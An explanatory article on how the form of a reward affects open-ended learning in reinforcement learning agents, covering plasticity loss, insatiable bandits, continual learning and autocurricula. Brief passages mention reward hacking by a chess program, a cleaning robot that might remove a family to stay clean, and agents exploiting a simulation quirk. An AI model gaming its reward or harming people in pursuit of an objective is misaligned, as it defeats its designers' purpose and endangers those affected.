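# How the form of the reward affects open-ended growth in learning agents

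## Reward, value and open-ended development

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes part of its environment, which is everything it interacts with, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that guides its learning. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train programs that play games, to control robots and to adjust language models to human feedback. When training works, the agent gets better at earning reward. Whether it also keeps acquiring new abilities, and for how long, depends partly on the form of the reward.

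### Reward and value

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), distinguishes several parts of a reinforcement learning system. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The reward function gives the agent a score at each step and so defines what training reinforces. In chess, it might give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

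A single reward says little about how well an agent is doing, since an action can cost something now and bring more later. What matters is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers usually discount it: for every step of delay they multiply a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The return from time t is then

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a robot stands where two corridors meet. The left corridor gives 5 points on the first step and nothing afterwards, so its return is 5. The right corridor gives nothing on the first two steps and 10 points on the third, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and the robot should go right. If γ were 0.5, the right corridor's return would be only 2.5 and the robot should go left. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, since changing it can change the best action even when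 the rewards stay the same.

The robot has to estimate the figure 8.1 from experience, and its value function is that learned estimate of the future reward that a state or plan will bring. Reward and value can differ even when the estimate is perfect. Along the right corridor, an accurate value function gives 8.1, then 9, then 10, while the robot has so far received nothing. They can also differ because the estimate is wrong. A robot that has always turned back after one step of the right corridor has seen only zeros there, so its value function rates that corridor as worthless and it keeps going left for its 5 points. The error is in the robot's estimate, though someone watching might blame the design of the reward function. Sutton and Barto point out that rewards come more or less directly from the environment, while the agent must keep re-estimating values throughout its lifetime. The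 correct values also change as the policy improves, because the return from a state depends on what the agent will do next.

Specifying a reward is therefore a different job from learning to pursue it. A designer can write "−1 for every step until the exit" in one line, but an agent may still need a great many attempts to get out of the maze. Even knowing all the rules may not be enough. Sutton and Barto point out that a person can understand a Rubik's cube completely and still be unable to solve it. They advise that a reward should express what the designer wants and leave open how to get it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game, which is a small case of reward hacking (earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose). But a program rewarded only for winning gets very little information, early on, about which of its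 moves were good.

### What counts as open-ended

Open-ended development is the continued acquisition of new abilities with no fixed end point. The difficulty in making this precise is that somebody has to judge what is new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build the judge into the definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, which might be designs, proofs or the successive policies of a learning agent. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. Call the expected error of that prediction ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

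- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
- Learnability: for any t′ between t and T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Studying more of the history makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails on novelty because the observer soon learns its statistics and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the novelty continues but learnability fails, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

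Because the definition is relative to an observer, the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A Go program that improves through self-play is open-ended to a strong human player, but not to an oracle that already knows perfect play and measures only its win rate against the program. The definition also allows for a time limit. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its behaviour stayed novel for about a month of training and then began to level off. They attribute the levelling off to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's network, neither of which is a property of the reward.

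Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, use a looser condition: a process is open-ended for a given observer if, at any time, it will eventually produce something else that the observer considers new. They apply this to goal-conditioned agents, whose policy and reward function both take a goal as an extra input. The same agent can be rewarded for opening a door when that is its goal, and for closing the door when the goal changes. The learning problem is open-ended if the goals come from an open-ended process.

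So a finite list of goals is not enough, because an agent that switches forever among a fixed set of skills keeps changing without adding anything new. Even an infinite supply of goals is not enough for most people's idea of development. Counting to ever larger numbers, or running at speeds ever closer to the agent's physical maximum, satisfies the definition if the observer is undemanding. Sigaud and colleagues suggest a stricter observer, or a process that also generates new kinds of goal, but they concede that new kinds can be trivial too.

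Both definitions describe what a system produces. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that they leave out whether the agent improves. An agent could generate novel and learnable policies indefinitely without gaining information that improves its performance. For example, a robot could keep inventing new gaits, each a recognisable elaboration of the last, without ever walking faster, farther or over rougher ground. Their alternative ties open-endedness to reward through the bit-equivalent, which is the least information about the environment needed to reach a given expected reward.

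The objection seems right, though Hughes and colleagues can partly answer it. The observer chooses the measure of error and so decides which features of an artifact matter. An observer who cares only about win rates will not find mere variety novel. But then the requirement of improvement comes from the choice of observer, not from the definition. Zhu and Van Roy's approach has the opposite weakness, because it does not count an ability that earns no reward, however remarkable.

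### Why development stops

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) gives two definitions of convergence for agents with a finite number of internal states, where a state includes memory, network weights and everything else in the agent. Roughly, an agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states that could produce its future behaviour can fall no further. Its performance has converged when performance can change only if the agent's internal state changes. Neither definition requires the behaviour to be good, so an agent can converge on poor behaviour as well as the best.

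A score that has levelled off does not by itself show why. Sometimes no further ability would raise it. The simplest example is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of a fixed number of levers with unknown average payouts. Once it has found the best lever, nothing else it could learn would earn it more. This limit depends on both the reward and the environment. With a reward of +1 for winning, an agent needs far less skill to reach the limit in noughts and crosses than in Go.

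In other cases higher scores are possible, but the rewards the agent receives do not lead it to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear example from the Atari game Assault. The agent stalled at a score of around 2,800, where the game enters a new phase that requires a previously useless action. Nothing in the agent's earlier rewards had favoured that action. A different reward might have helped, and so might more exploration.

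The third possibility is that the agent can no longer learn, even though the objective still requires new abilities and the rewards would lead to them. Of the three, this is the easiest to mistake for a fault of the reward, because a designer who sees an agent fail to improve will naturally look first at what it is rewarded for.

### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a neural network's ability to learn from new data, and long training can destroy it. Losing plasticity is different from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the loss of plasticity in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They turned it into a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, and trained one network on the tasks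 in turn. The tasks stay equally hard throughout, so a drop in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning. On early tasks the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task it was at best slightly better than a linear network, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, and with some settings it was worse.

Their experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant" bears more directly on rewards. The ant's reward depended on how far it moved forward and how much effort it used, and it learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and the ant did well until the first change and then worse and worse. In the other, they held the friction constant for 50 million steps. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and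 then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode, although neither the reward function nor the environment had changed. Most of the network's units had become dormant, and its weights had kept growing.

The remedy makes the diagnosis convincing. Dohare and colleagues used an algorithm they call continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random starting values. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it prevented the collapse without any change to the reward.

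A network can become worse at learning even on a task that never changes, partly because the agent's own behaviour changes, and with it the data and the values the network has to learn. To isolate this effect, Nikishin and colleagues saved an Atari agent's policy every 10 million frames and then trained a network to predict the returns under each saved policy in turn. A network carried over from one policy to the next took longer and longer to fit the new values, though a freshly initialised network could fit each of them. A value function can therefore fall behind as the agent improves.

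Larger language models keep their ability to learn for longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the word-embedding table) on eight languages in rotation. After each cycle, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. The two smallest models got worse at learning it after the first cycle, and a model of 83 million parameters only after the seventh. The amount of training before the decline grew with model size raised to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size multiplies that amount by about 1.8. Extrapolated to a billion parameters, well beyond the sizes tested, the trend puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. The effects were small in percentage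 terms, but nothing in the trend suggests that scale alone removes the problem.

Such experiments may exaggerate the loss of plasticity, because most of them switch abruptly from one task to the next, which seldom happens in the world. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task gradually into the next, and the loss of plasticity was much milder. But abrupt changes can't be the only cause. The ant collapsed on a floor that never changed, and the three smallest language models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested on a constant mixture of all eight languages also eventually lost plasticity.

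In practice, the causes of a plateau are hard to tell apart. A survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, links lost plasticity to inflated value estimates and insufficient exploration, so an agent whose network has lost plasticity can look like one that just hasn't explored enough. Exploration may also affect plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that how much a PPO agent's actions vary at random, which governs how widely it explores, significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

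Nikishin and colleagues devised a test that can help show whether a stalled agent's network is holding it back. They freeze the network's last layers, then add the output of a new, trainable set of layers and subtract the output of a frozen copy of that set. The two outputs cancel at first, so the agent's predictions don't change, and the number of trainable parameters stays the same. If the agent then starts to improve, the old network was probably holding it back. In the Atari game Phoenix, where the agent had stalled completely, the change doubled its final score. In Assault it made no difference, which fits the explanation that the agent had never found the action it needed. The researchers call lost plasticity their best interpretation of such recoveries, since there is no direct measure of plasticity to check it against.

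## When a fixed reward leaves nothing more to learn

A learner may run out of things to learn even if its network stays plastic, it explores widely and it has unlimited time. This happens if it reaches a point beyond which no further knowledge would earn it more reward. Zhu and Van Roy offer a way to calculate whether such a point exists in bandits, the lever-pulling problems mentioned earlier.

A bandit agent's actions never change the environment, so it has nothing to plan for. Its only difficulty is that the reward for each action, or arm, is unknown. Rewards usually vary at random around an average, so the agent has to pull an arm several times to estimate its average, and each pull of a poor arm yields less reward on average than a pull of a better one.

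### How much a reward requires an agent to know

Zhu and Van Roy write θ (theta) for whatever is unknown about the environment at the start, for example the average payout of each arm. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ (rho) as

B(ρ) = the lowest possible I(θ; A), among all ways of choosing an action A that bring an expected reward of at least ρ.

The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much knowing either θ or A reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the agent's choice A is independent of θ, and it rises as the choice depends more closely on θ.

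Suppose one of eight arms gives 1 point and the others give nothing, and each arm is equally likely to be the winner. An agent that picks blindly earns an eighth of a point on average, so earning that much takes no information. To earn the full point every time, the agent must know which arm wins, which takes three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits. Averaging half a point takes only about 0.6 bits, because a tip that is right half the time is enough. Multiplying every reward by a thousand doesn't change how much information the agent needs, since it still has to pick out one arm in eight.

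Zhu and Van Roy test for open-endedness by finding the bit-equivalent of an agent's expected reward at each step and averaging these values from the start up to time T. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. For example, the average might rise from 10 bits after 100 steps to 100 bits after 1,000 steps, and keep growing at that rate without end. An average that rises by a fixed number of bits each time T doubles grows too slowly to qualify.

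The condition requires only that some agent could do this, so an environment can be open-ended even when a particular agent makes no progress in it because of its own limits.

### Why ordinary bandits run out

With a finite number of arms K, the bit-equivalent is at most log₂ K, because that many bits are enough to identify any one arm. For example, an agent with 1,000 arms never needs more than about 10 bits. Now suppose eight arms each have a payout between 0 and 1, and the rewards contain no noise. One pull reveals a number with infinitely many decimal places, which is formally an infinite amount of information, but 3 bits are still enough to identify the best arm. Zhu and Van Roy therefore count only the information an agent needs to choose its action.

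Learning can slow down even when an agent has infinitely many actions. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of d numbers, and its payout is a weighted sum of those numbers. The agent can choose among infinitely many lists, but it has only d unknown weights to learn. Because its measurements are noisy, each further bit of precision about the same quantity takes about four times as many measurements as the last. Zhu and Van Roy prove that with normally distributed noise, the agent's total information after T steps grows at most on the order of d log T. For ten unknown weights, if the weights and the noise all have variance 1, their bound is about 100 bits after a million steps and 150 bits after a billion.

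An infinite supply of unrelated arms does not sustain open-ended learning either. After T pulls the agent has tried at most T arms, and their payouts give no information about the rest. The most it can do is identify the best arm it has tried, which takes at most log₂ T bits, or about 20 bits after a million pulls. This limit holds even when payouts are unbounded. The best arm found so far then keeps getting better as the agent searches, but finding it takes hardly any more knowledge than before. A similar limit applies to the usual models in which the payout is an unknown smooth function of some adjustable settings, because neighbouring settings have nearly the same payout and the agent learns little new by trying them.

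### A bandit that never runs out

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that meets their condition and call it the insatiable linear bandit. At each step, the agent switches on any finite number of features from an endless list. Its reward is the sum of their values, plus noise. Each feature's value is drawn once from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1.

About 16% of the features are worth more than zero. Switching on a feature at random loses 1 point on average, so an agent that knows nothing about the features does best to leave them all off and get a reward of zero. If it knows what one feature is worth, it can switch that feature on only when the worth is positive. This adds about 0.083 to the expected reward, which is a 16% chance of a positive worth times an average positive worth of about 0.53. Knowing twelve features gives an expected reward of about 1, knowing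 a hundred gives 8.3, and knowing a thousand gives 83.

The agent only needs to know whether to use each feature, and since most features aren't worth using, that takes about 0.63 bits per feature. So 63 bits are enough for 8.3 points and 631 bits for 83. A better agent might need fewer bits, but there is a minimum. Zhu and Van Roy show that if the agent switches on x features on average, and its choice carries I nats of information about them (a nat is about 1.44 bits), its expected reward is at most √(2Ix) − x. The first term is the most the agent can gain by using the information to choose better features, and the second is the average loss from switching features on. This bound is largest when x is I/2, where it equals I/2. Each point of expected reward therefore requires at least 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, and 83 points require at least 240 bits. Because there is no highest reward, no amount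 of information is ever enough, whereas 3 bits always suffice with eight arms.

Thompson sampling, a widely used method for bandits, fails in the insatiable bandit. An agent using it keeps a probability distribution over θ. At each step it draws one θ from that distribution and takes the action that would be best if the draw were true. The method normally explores well, because an arm the agent is unsure about sometimes gets a high draw and the agent then tries it. But here each untested feature has a 16% chance of a positive draw, so with infinitely many untested features the agent would have to switch on infinitely many at once. The method also fails with a large finite number of features, because a positive draw for an untested feature is unrelated to the feature's real worth, which is still −1 on average. With 1,000 untested features, the agent switches on about 159 and loses about 159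 points.

A designer could instead tell the agent to permanently ignore everything after the first 100 features. This turns the open-ended environment into an ordinary bandit. The agent can learn safely, but its expected reward can't exceed 8.3, and it never needs more than 100 bits.

Lengthening the list gradually works. Zhu and Van Roy's agent runs Thompson sampling in periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In each long period, it considers a number of features proportional to the period's length. If a period lasts n steps and the agent considers αn features, the most reward it could get in the period is about 0.083αn², while the reward it loses by trying the features out grows roughly as α²n². A small enough α therefore keeps the loss well below the reward available. The proof uses very conservative constants, which allow only about one new feature for every 20,000 steps. Even so, the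 reward per step rises in proportion to time, and the information needed to get that reward rises too. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that no agent can make the average reward per step grow faster than that.

All three agents have the same reward and environment, but only the agent with growing targets keeps learning. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that somebody has to supply the sequence of targets. That is easy in this example because the features come in a list.

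They also acknowledge that their definition covers only bandits, and not yet environments that have states or change over time. This is a serious limitation for studying new abilities, because in a bandit no action makes another one possible, so an agent can't build one skill on top of another. The features in the insatiable bandit are also unrelated, so learning one doesn't help with the next. The agent just acquires an ever longer list of switch settings, which many people wouldn't call development.

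Another limit is that the bit-equivalent measures information about the environment, and an agent can have all of that information and still lack skill. An agent that knows the rules of Go has no more information to gain about the game, so the bit-equivalent of perfect play is zero. Yet the agent can improve for a very long time by working out what follows from the rules. An environment that fails Zhu and Van Roy's condition may therefore still leave an agent a great deal to learn, although one that meets it does require ever more knowledge.

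### Whether every fixed purpose saturates

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, make the much broader claim that performance under any fixed purpose eventually levels off, however much computing power the agent has. They argue that a purpose determines which signals are relevant, so an agent with a fixed purpose draws its experience from a fixed domain. Let P(E) be the best performance the agent could reach with experience E. They assume that more experience never lowers P and that P has an upper bound, which they note is trivially true if the domain is finite. P must therefore converge as experience grows. They conclude that progress can resume only if the agent changes its purposes.

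The two assumptions imply that performance converges, but it might converge to a level below the ceiling. The robot that always takes the left corridor keeps gathering experience, but its performance settles at 5, while the ceiling is 8.1. Hegelich and colleagues state that any growing stream of experience brings performance within a chosen distance of the ceiling in finitely many steps. That also requires assuming that the stream eventually includes everything relevant. The assumption that experience never hurts describes an idealised learner, as they acknowledge, and it did not hold for the simulated ant that collapsed on an unchanging floor.

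The insatiable linear bandit violates the argument's assumption of an upper bound because its reward is fixed but has no maximum. A fair reply is that real objectives nearly always have a maximum. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no return can exceed 10.

A reward with an upper limit can still leave an agent with more to learn. In a variant by Zhu and Van Roy, the insatiable logistic bandit, the reward is the total worth x of the chosen features passed through the logistic function, g(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a reward of 0.5, a total of 5 gives 0.993 and a total of 10 gives 0.99995. The reward can never reach 1, but learning more can always bring it closer. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an expected reward of ρ requires at least 2 log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) − 2 bits of information. That is 11.3 bits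 for a reward of 0.99, 17.9 bits for 0.999 and 24.6 bits for 0.9999. Each tenfold cut in the gap between the expected reward and 1 raises the minimum by 6.6 bits.

An agent can keep up with this demand by trying one new feature per step and keeping the good ones. Its expected shortfall after t steps is at most about 4.5 × 0.943ᵗ, so its expected reward is at least 0.987 after 100 steps and at least 0.99996 after 200. Because the shortfall shrinks exponentially, the information required grows in proportion to time, and the environment is open-ended even though its reward is bounded. The proof assumes rewards without noise, but Zhu and Van Roy say extending it to random win-or-lose rewards poses no further technical difficulty.

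Hegelich and colleagues are therefore right that a bounded score levels off, but this doesn't mean that the agent has nothing left to learn. The conclusion that learning ends depends on a further premise, that the domain runs out. An agent can exhaust eight arms but not an endless list of features, even though its purpose is the same in both cases. A later step in Hegelich and colleagues' argument supports this reading. They show that if an agent forms new purposes only by combining a finite stock of old ones, the combinations also run out and saturation returns.

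In practice, though, a bounded reward can level off so much that an agent has almost no reason to keep learning, even when there is always more to learn. In its second hundred steps, the logistic agent examines as many new features as in its first hundred, but gains at most about a hundredth of a point. An agent that learned from a noisy score would have trouble detecting such a small gain, and a designer would probably not pay for the extra training.

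### Problems in which the best agents never stop learning

An agent may also have to keep learning because what it has learned goes out of date. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. It defines stopping in terms of a set of fixed ways of behaving, called a basis, such as all the policies that a neural network of a given size can express, with one policy for each setting of its weights. A learning rule picks a member of the set after each new experience. An agent can stop learning if there is at least one possible course of events after which it behaves like the same member forever. The problem is continual if none of the best agents can stop learning in this sense.

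Abel and colleagues' first example has ten small grid worlds with the same squares and moves but different walls and reward locations. At every step there is a 0.001 chance of a switch to another grid, and nothing the agent observes identifies the current one. They compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each position. One version always moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. The other moved its estimates less and less until they stopped changing. Over 250 runs, the version that kept adjusting earned more reward on average. They call this conclusion unsurprising, but the other version converges, which researchers usually want a learning algorithm to do.

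The rewards in the first example change along with the grid. In the second, the reward function stays fixed. The agent gets +1 for labeling an object correctly and −1 for labeling it incorrectly, while the mixture of objects and labels shifts over time. Whether this is a continual learning problem depends on how much the mixture shifts. If one classifier is best throughout, the agent can find it and stop learning.

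The definition depends on the choice of basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, a problem that is continual under one basis is not continual under some other. For example, if the whole Q-learning procedure counts as a single fixed way of behaving, the agent has settled on it from the first step. They reply that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because limits on memory and computation determine which policies an agent can have at any moment. That seems reasonable for a neural network, where the line between weights and learning rule is clear. Still, whether an agent ever stops learning depends partly on how we describe it.

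Continual learning in this sense also does not have to be open-ended. The agent in the ten grids relearns the same ten solutions for as long as it runs, and a larger agent could store all ten and work out which one it needed.

*Position* (2026) argues for continual learning in systems already in use, and applies the definition to agents that receive measurable feedback after deployment. Developers usually train a policy and then freeze it. The paper argues instead that no fixed policy the agent can learn is optimal, so the best agent keeps updating. Whether that holds for a given product is an empirical question, since freezing the policy does no harm if the agent can learn one that is good enough.

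### Small agents in a big world

Even if the world never changes, an agent may be too small to represent everything it needs to learn. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call this idea the big world hypothesis. According to a summary of an early talk by Javed in *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), from the Alberta research institute Amii, for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best value function and policy even with infinite data.

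Suppose a cleaning robot has only enough memory to store a plan for one room, but works in a house with ten. The house never changes, and neither does the reward, which is the amount of dirt collected. If the robot learned one compromise plan for all ten rooms and kept it, it would clean every room rather badly. It would do better to relearn each room as it enters, overwriting the plan for the last one. Researchers call this tracking, as opposed to converging on a single solution. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver showed that tracking can do better than converging even in problems that never change. In a simple constructed example, it did better than any converging algorithm could, and they found the same advantage in computer Go.

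The limit in a big world comes from the learner's size, so a larger learner should do better. According to *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), increasing an agent's capacity in a good test environment should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. Doubling an agent's size is therefore a practical check. If its reward doesn't rise, the world is probably not too big for it, and the plateau has another cause.

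Finite memory also limits how high any real agent can score on Zhu and Van Roy's measure. If an agent has a total of b bits of memory, its actions can reflect at most b bits of information about the environment, however long it learns, so its average bit-equivalent can never exceed b. The agent that succeeds in the insatiable bandit escapes this limit only because it can remember an ever longer list of features. For a network with billions of weights, the limit may be too high to matter, but an agent of fixed size that keeps learning forever must eventually start replacing what it knows.

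Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, ensure that the agent is always smaller than its world by treating it as a computation running inside that world. A pattern of cells can similarly act as a computer inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to their neighbours. They give the agent an objective called interactivity, which is high when its behaviour keeps becoming more complex while staying predictable from its past experience. Under this objective, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In their experiments, ordinary deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity even though the objective rewarded continued learning, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew larger.

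The result of Lewandowski and colleagues depends on their objective, which they designed to reward continual adaptation. Most rewards don't do that, and a bigger world gives an agent more to learn only if the reward depends on the world's details. For example, a robot that earns a point for every step it stands still has nothing more to learn once it has learned to stand still, however big its world is.

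## What a simple reward produces in a complex world

The robot that earns a point for every time step it stands still has little to learn only because nothing in that example could knock it over or cut its power. If it had to stand for a hundred years on a battery that lasts a day, it would earn more if it could find electricity, repair its joints and persuade people not to move it. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton used examples like this to hypothesise that maximising a single reward, even a very simple one, could produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence, provided the environment is rich enough.

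### The argument that reward is enough

AI researchers have usually studied abilities one at a time, with a separate goal for each. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides on the article, gives the examples of perception, where the goal is to recognise objects, and language, where it is to predict the next word. Silver and colleagues think one goal can replace all of these. Their reasoning has four steps:

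1. An agent succeeds to the extent that it collects reward over time.
2. In a complex environment, collecting a lot of reward takes many different abilities.
3. An agent that collects a lot of reward there must therefore have those abilities, even though nobody rewarded them separately.
4. A sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agent could acquire them by trial and error.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is to be less hungry. To earn that one reward through the winter, the squirrel needs perception to recognise good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose hiding places, memory to find those places months later, and some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels that might steal the nuts.

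DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with a reward that depended only on the result of each game. Go players treat openings, local tactics and endgames as separate skills, and AlphaZero learned all of them from this one reward. In chess, the same reward led to different abilities, such as keeping its pieces mobile. This fits the idea that the environment largely determines what an agent must be able to do.

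The most extreme example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. At first it needs to tell round pebbles from others, pick them up and find its way to a beach. It could collect more by learning how tides move pebbles, using vehicles, persuading people to join in, quarrying rock to shape new pebbles, and eventually running a pebble-collecting company. Rewarding only pebbles can therefore favor a skill as seemingly unrelated as negotiation, because negotiation brings in more of them. The example relies on there being no practical limit to the number of pebbles, since an agent that only had to fill a basket could stop learning once it was able to gather pebbles from a beach.

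The second step is less secure than the examples make it look. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expect this robot to need language to predict mess from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. A designer has to add constraints to prevent that, and much of the intelligence in the robot's behaviour then comes from the designer.

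The example shows that nobody can infer a particular list of abilities from a reward. An agent needs only the abilities that its best available method uses, and the designer may never have considered that method. The example doesn't show that a simple reward fails to produce capable agents, because getting rid of a family would also take considerable ability.

### Fixed rewards with changing opponents and tasks

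The best experimental evidence comes from training agents with a fixed reward function while their opponents or tasks keep changing. When the agents create the new challenges themselves, for example by becoming better opponents, researchers call the sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Hiders earn +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. Seekers earn the opposite, and any agent that strays too far from the play area loses 10 points. Each episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers can't move and no one earns any reward, so the hiders have time to prepare. The arena contains randomly placed walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab the boxes and ramps or lock them in place,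 but the reward function has no term for doing so.

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump over the walls. After only 10 million more, the hiders started moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building anything.

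Baker and colleagues expected that to be the last stage. But after a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders responded by locking every box in advance, which was the sixth stage. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the game probably won't produce more stages, because its possible strategies are limited.

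The reward barely reflected this progress. The game is zero-sum, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had discovered the defence against box-riding.

In 2019, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) with a simulated two-legged walker. The challenge comes from the terrain, while the reward stays the same. On every terrain, the walker earns points for moving forward, loses a little for effort and loses 100 if it falls. POET repeatedly alters the gaps, stumps and roughness of existing terrains, and it keeps a new terrain only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each terrain has its own walker, but a walker from another terrain takes its place if it does better there.

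These transfers were important. On flat ground, one walker had learned to move with a knee close to the floor. Its descendant on a terrain with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when POET moved that descendant back to flat ground, it walked better than the original. Training directly on the hardest terrains failed because the easiest improvements led away from a good solution. POET's walkers solved some of those terrains after training on others that nobody would have picked as preparation.

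Growth slowed in the original POET because its terrain generator could produce only a few kinds of obstacle. Wang and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a more flexible generator, which kept producing new terrains that the walkers could solve long after the original had slowed. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) add that POET needs a great deal of computing, is hard to extend to several agents at once, and has no clear way to apply what its walkers have learned to tasks they haven't seen.

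DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), varies the goals as well as the surroundings. Each agent moves around a simulated three-dimensional world and receives a goal made of simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or keeping an opponent out of sight. The reward is 1 at every step when the goal holds and 0 otherwise. The system selects tasks that suit the agent's current level, and each new generation of agents learns partly from the best of the previous generation. The fifth and final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent trained for 200 billion steps.

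Performance on unseen tasks improved through all five generations. By the end, the agents could earn at least some reward on every computer-generated test task except a few that were impossible even for people. Earning some reward is a weak standard, though, and every goal was built from the same fixed set of relations. AdA, the agent whose behaviour eventually levelled off, learned in a later, larger version of this world.

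Pantè and colleagues used a model that understands video to choose the tasks. Their agents share a team reward and fight small battles from the strategy game StarCraft against the game's built-in opponents. After every 10 million steps of training, the model watches a recording of one battle and picks the next battle from a list. In one case the agents had won no games, but the video showed them gaining a large advantage in numbers and then wasting it. The model kept them on the same battle, and their win rate rose to about 80%.

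After 16 tasks chosen in this way, the agents trained for another 10 million steps on each of three unfamiliar maps and won 53%, 84% and 76% of their games. Agents that had trained on randomly chosen tasks won 49%, 0% and 59%, so the choice of tasks made a large difference on the second map and little on the first. When the model received a written summary without the video, the figures were 51%, 0% and 21%. The experiment shows that the order of tasks can speed up learning, but with only 12 training maps and every run ending after 16 tasks, it can't show whether learning would have continued.

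### How much of the growth comes from the reward

Baker and colleagues also ran variations of the hide-and-seek experiment that let us compare the effects of the reward, the environment and the learner. When the reward stayed the same but the arena was less varied, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes just ran away holding boxes as shields. The learner's batch size also mattered. The standard agents learned from batches of 64,000 pieces of experience, and training never succeeded with batches of 16,000 or 8,000.

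Baker and colleagues also changed the reward, training agents that earned points for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also counted their rotation and speed, because there were then many more ways for a situation to be new. The growth therefore depended on all three factors, and it makes little sense to credit the reward with a fixed share of it.

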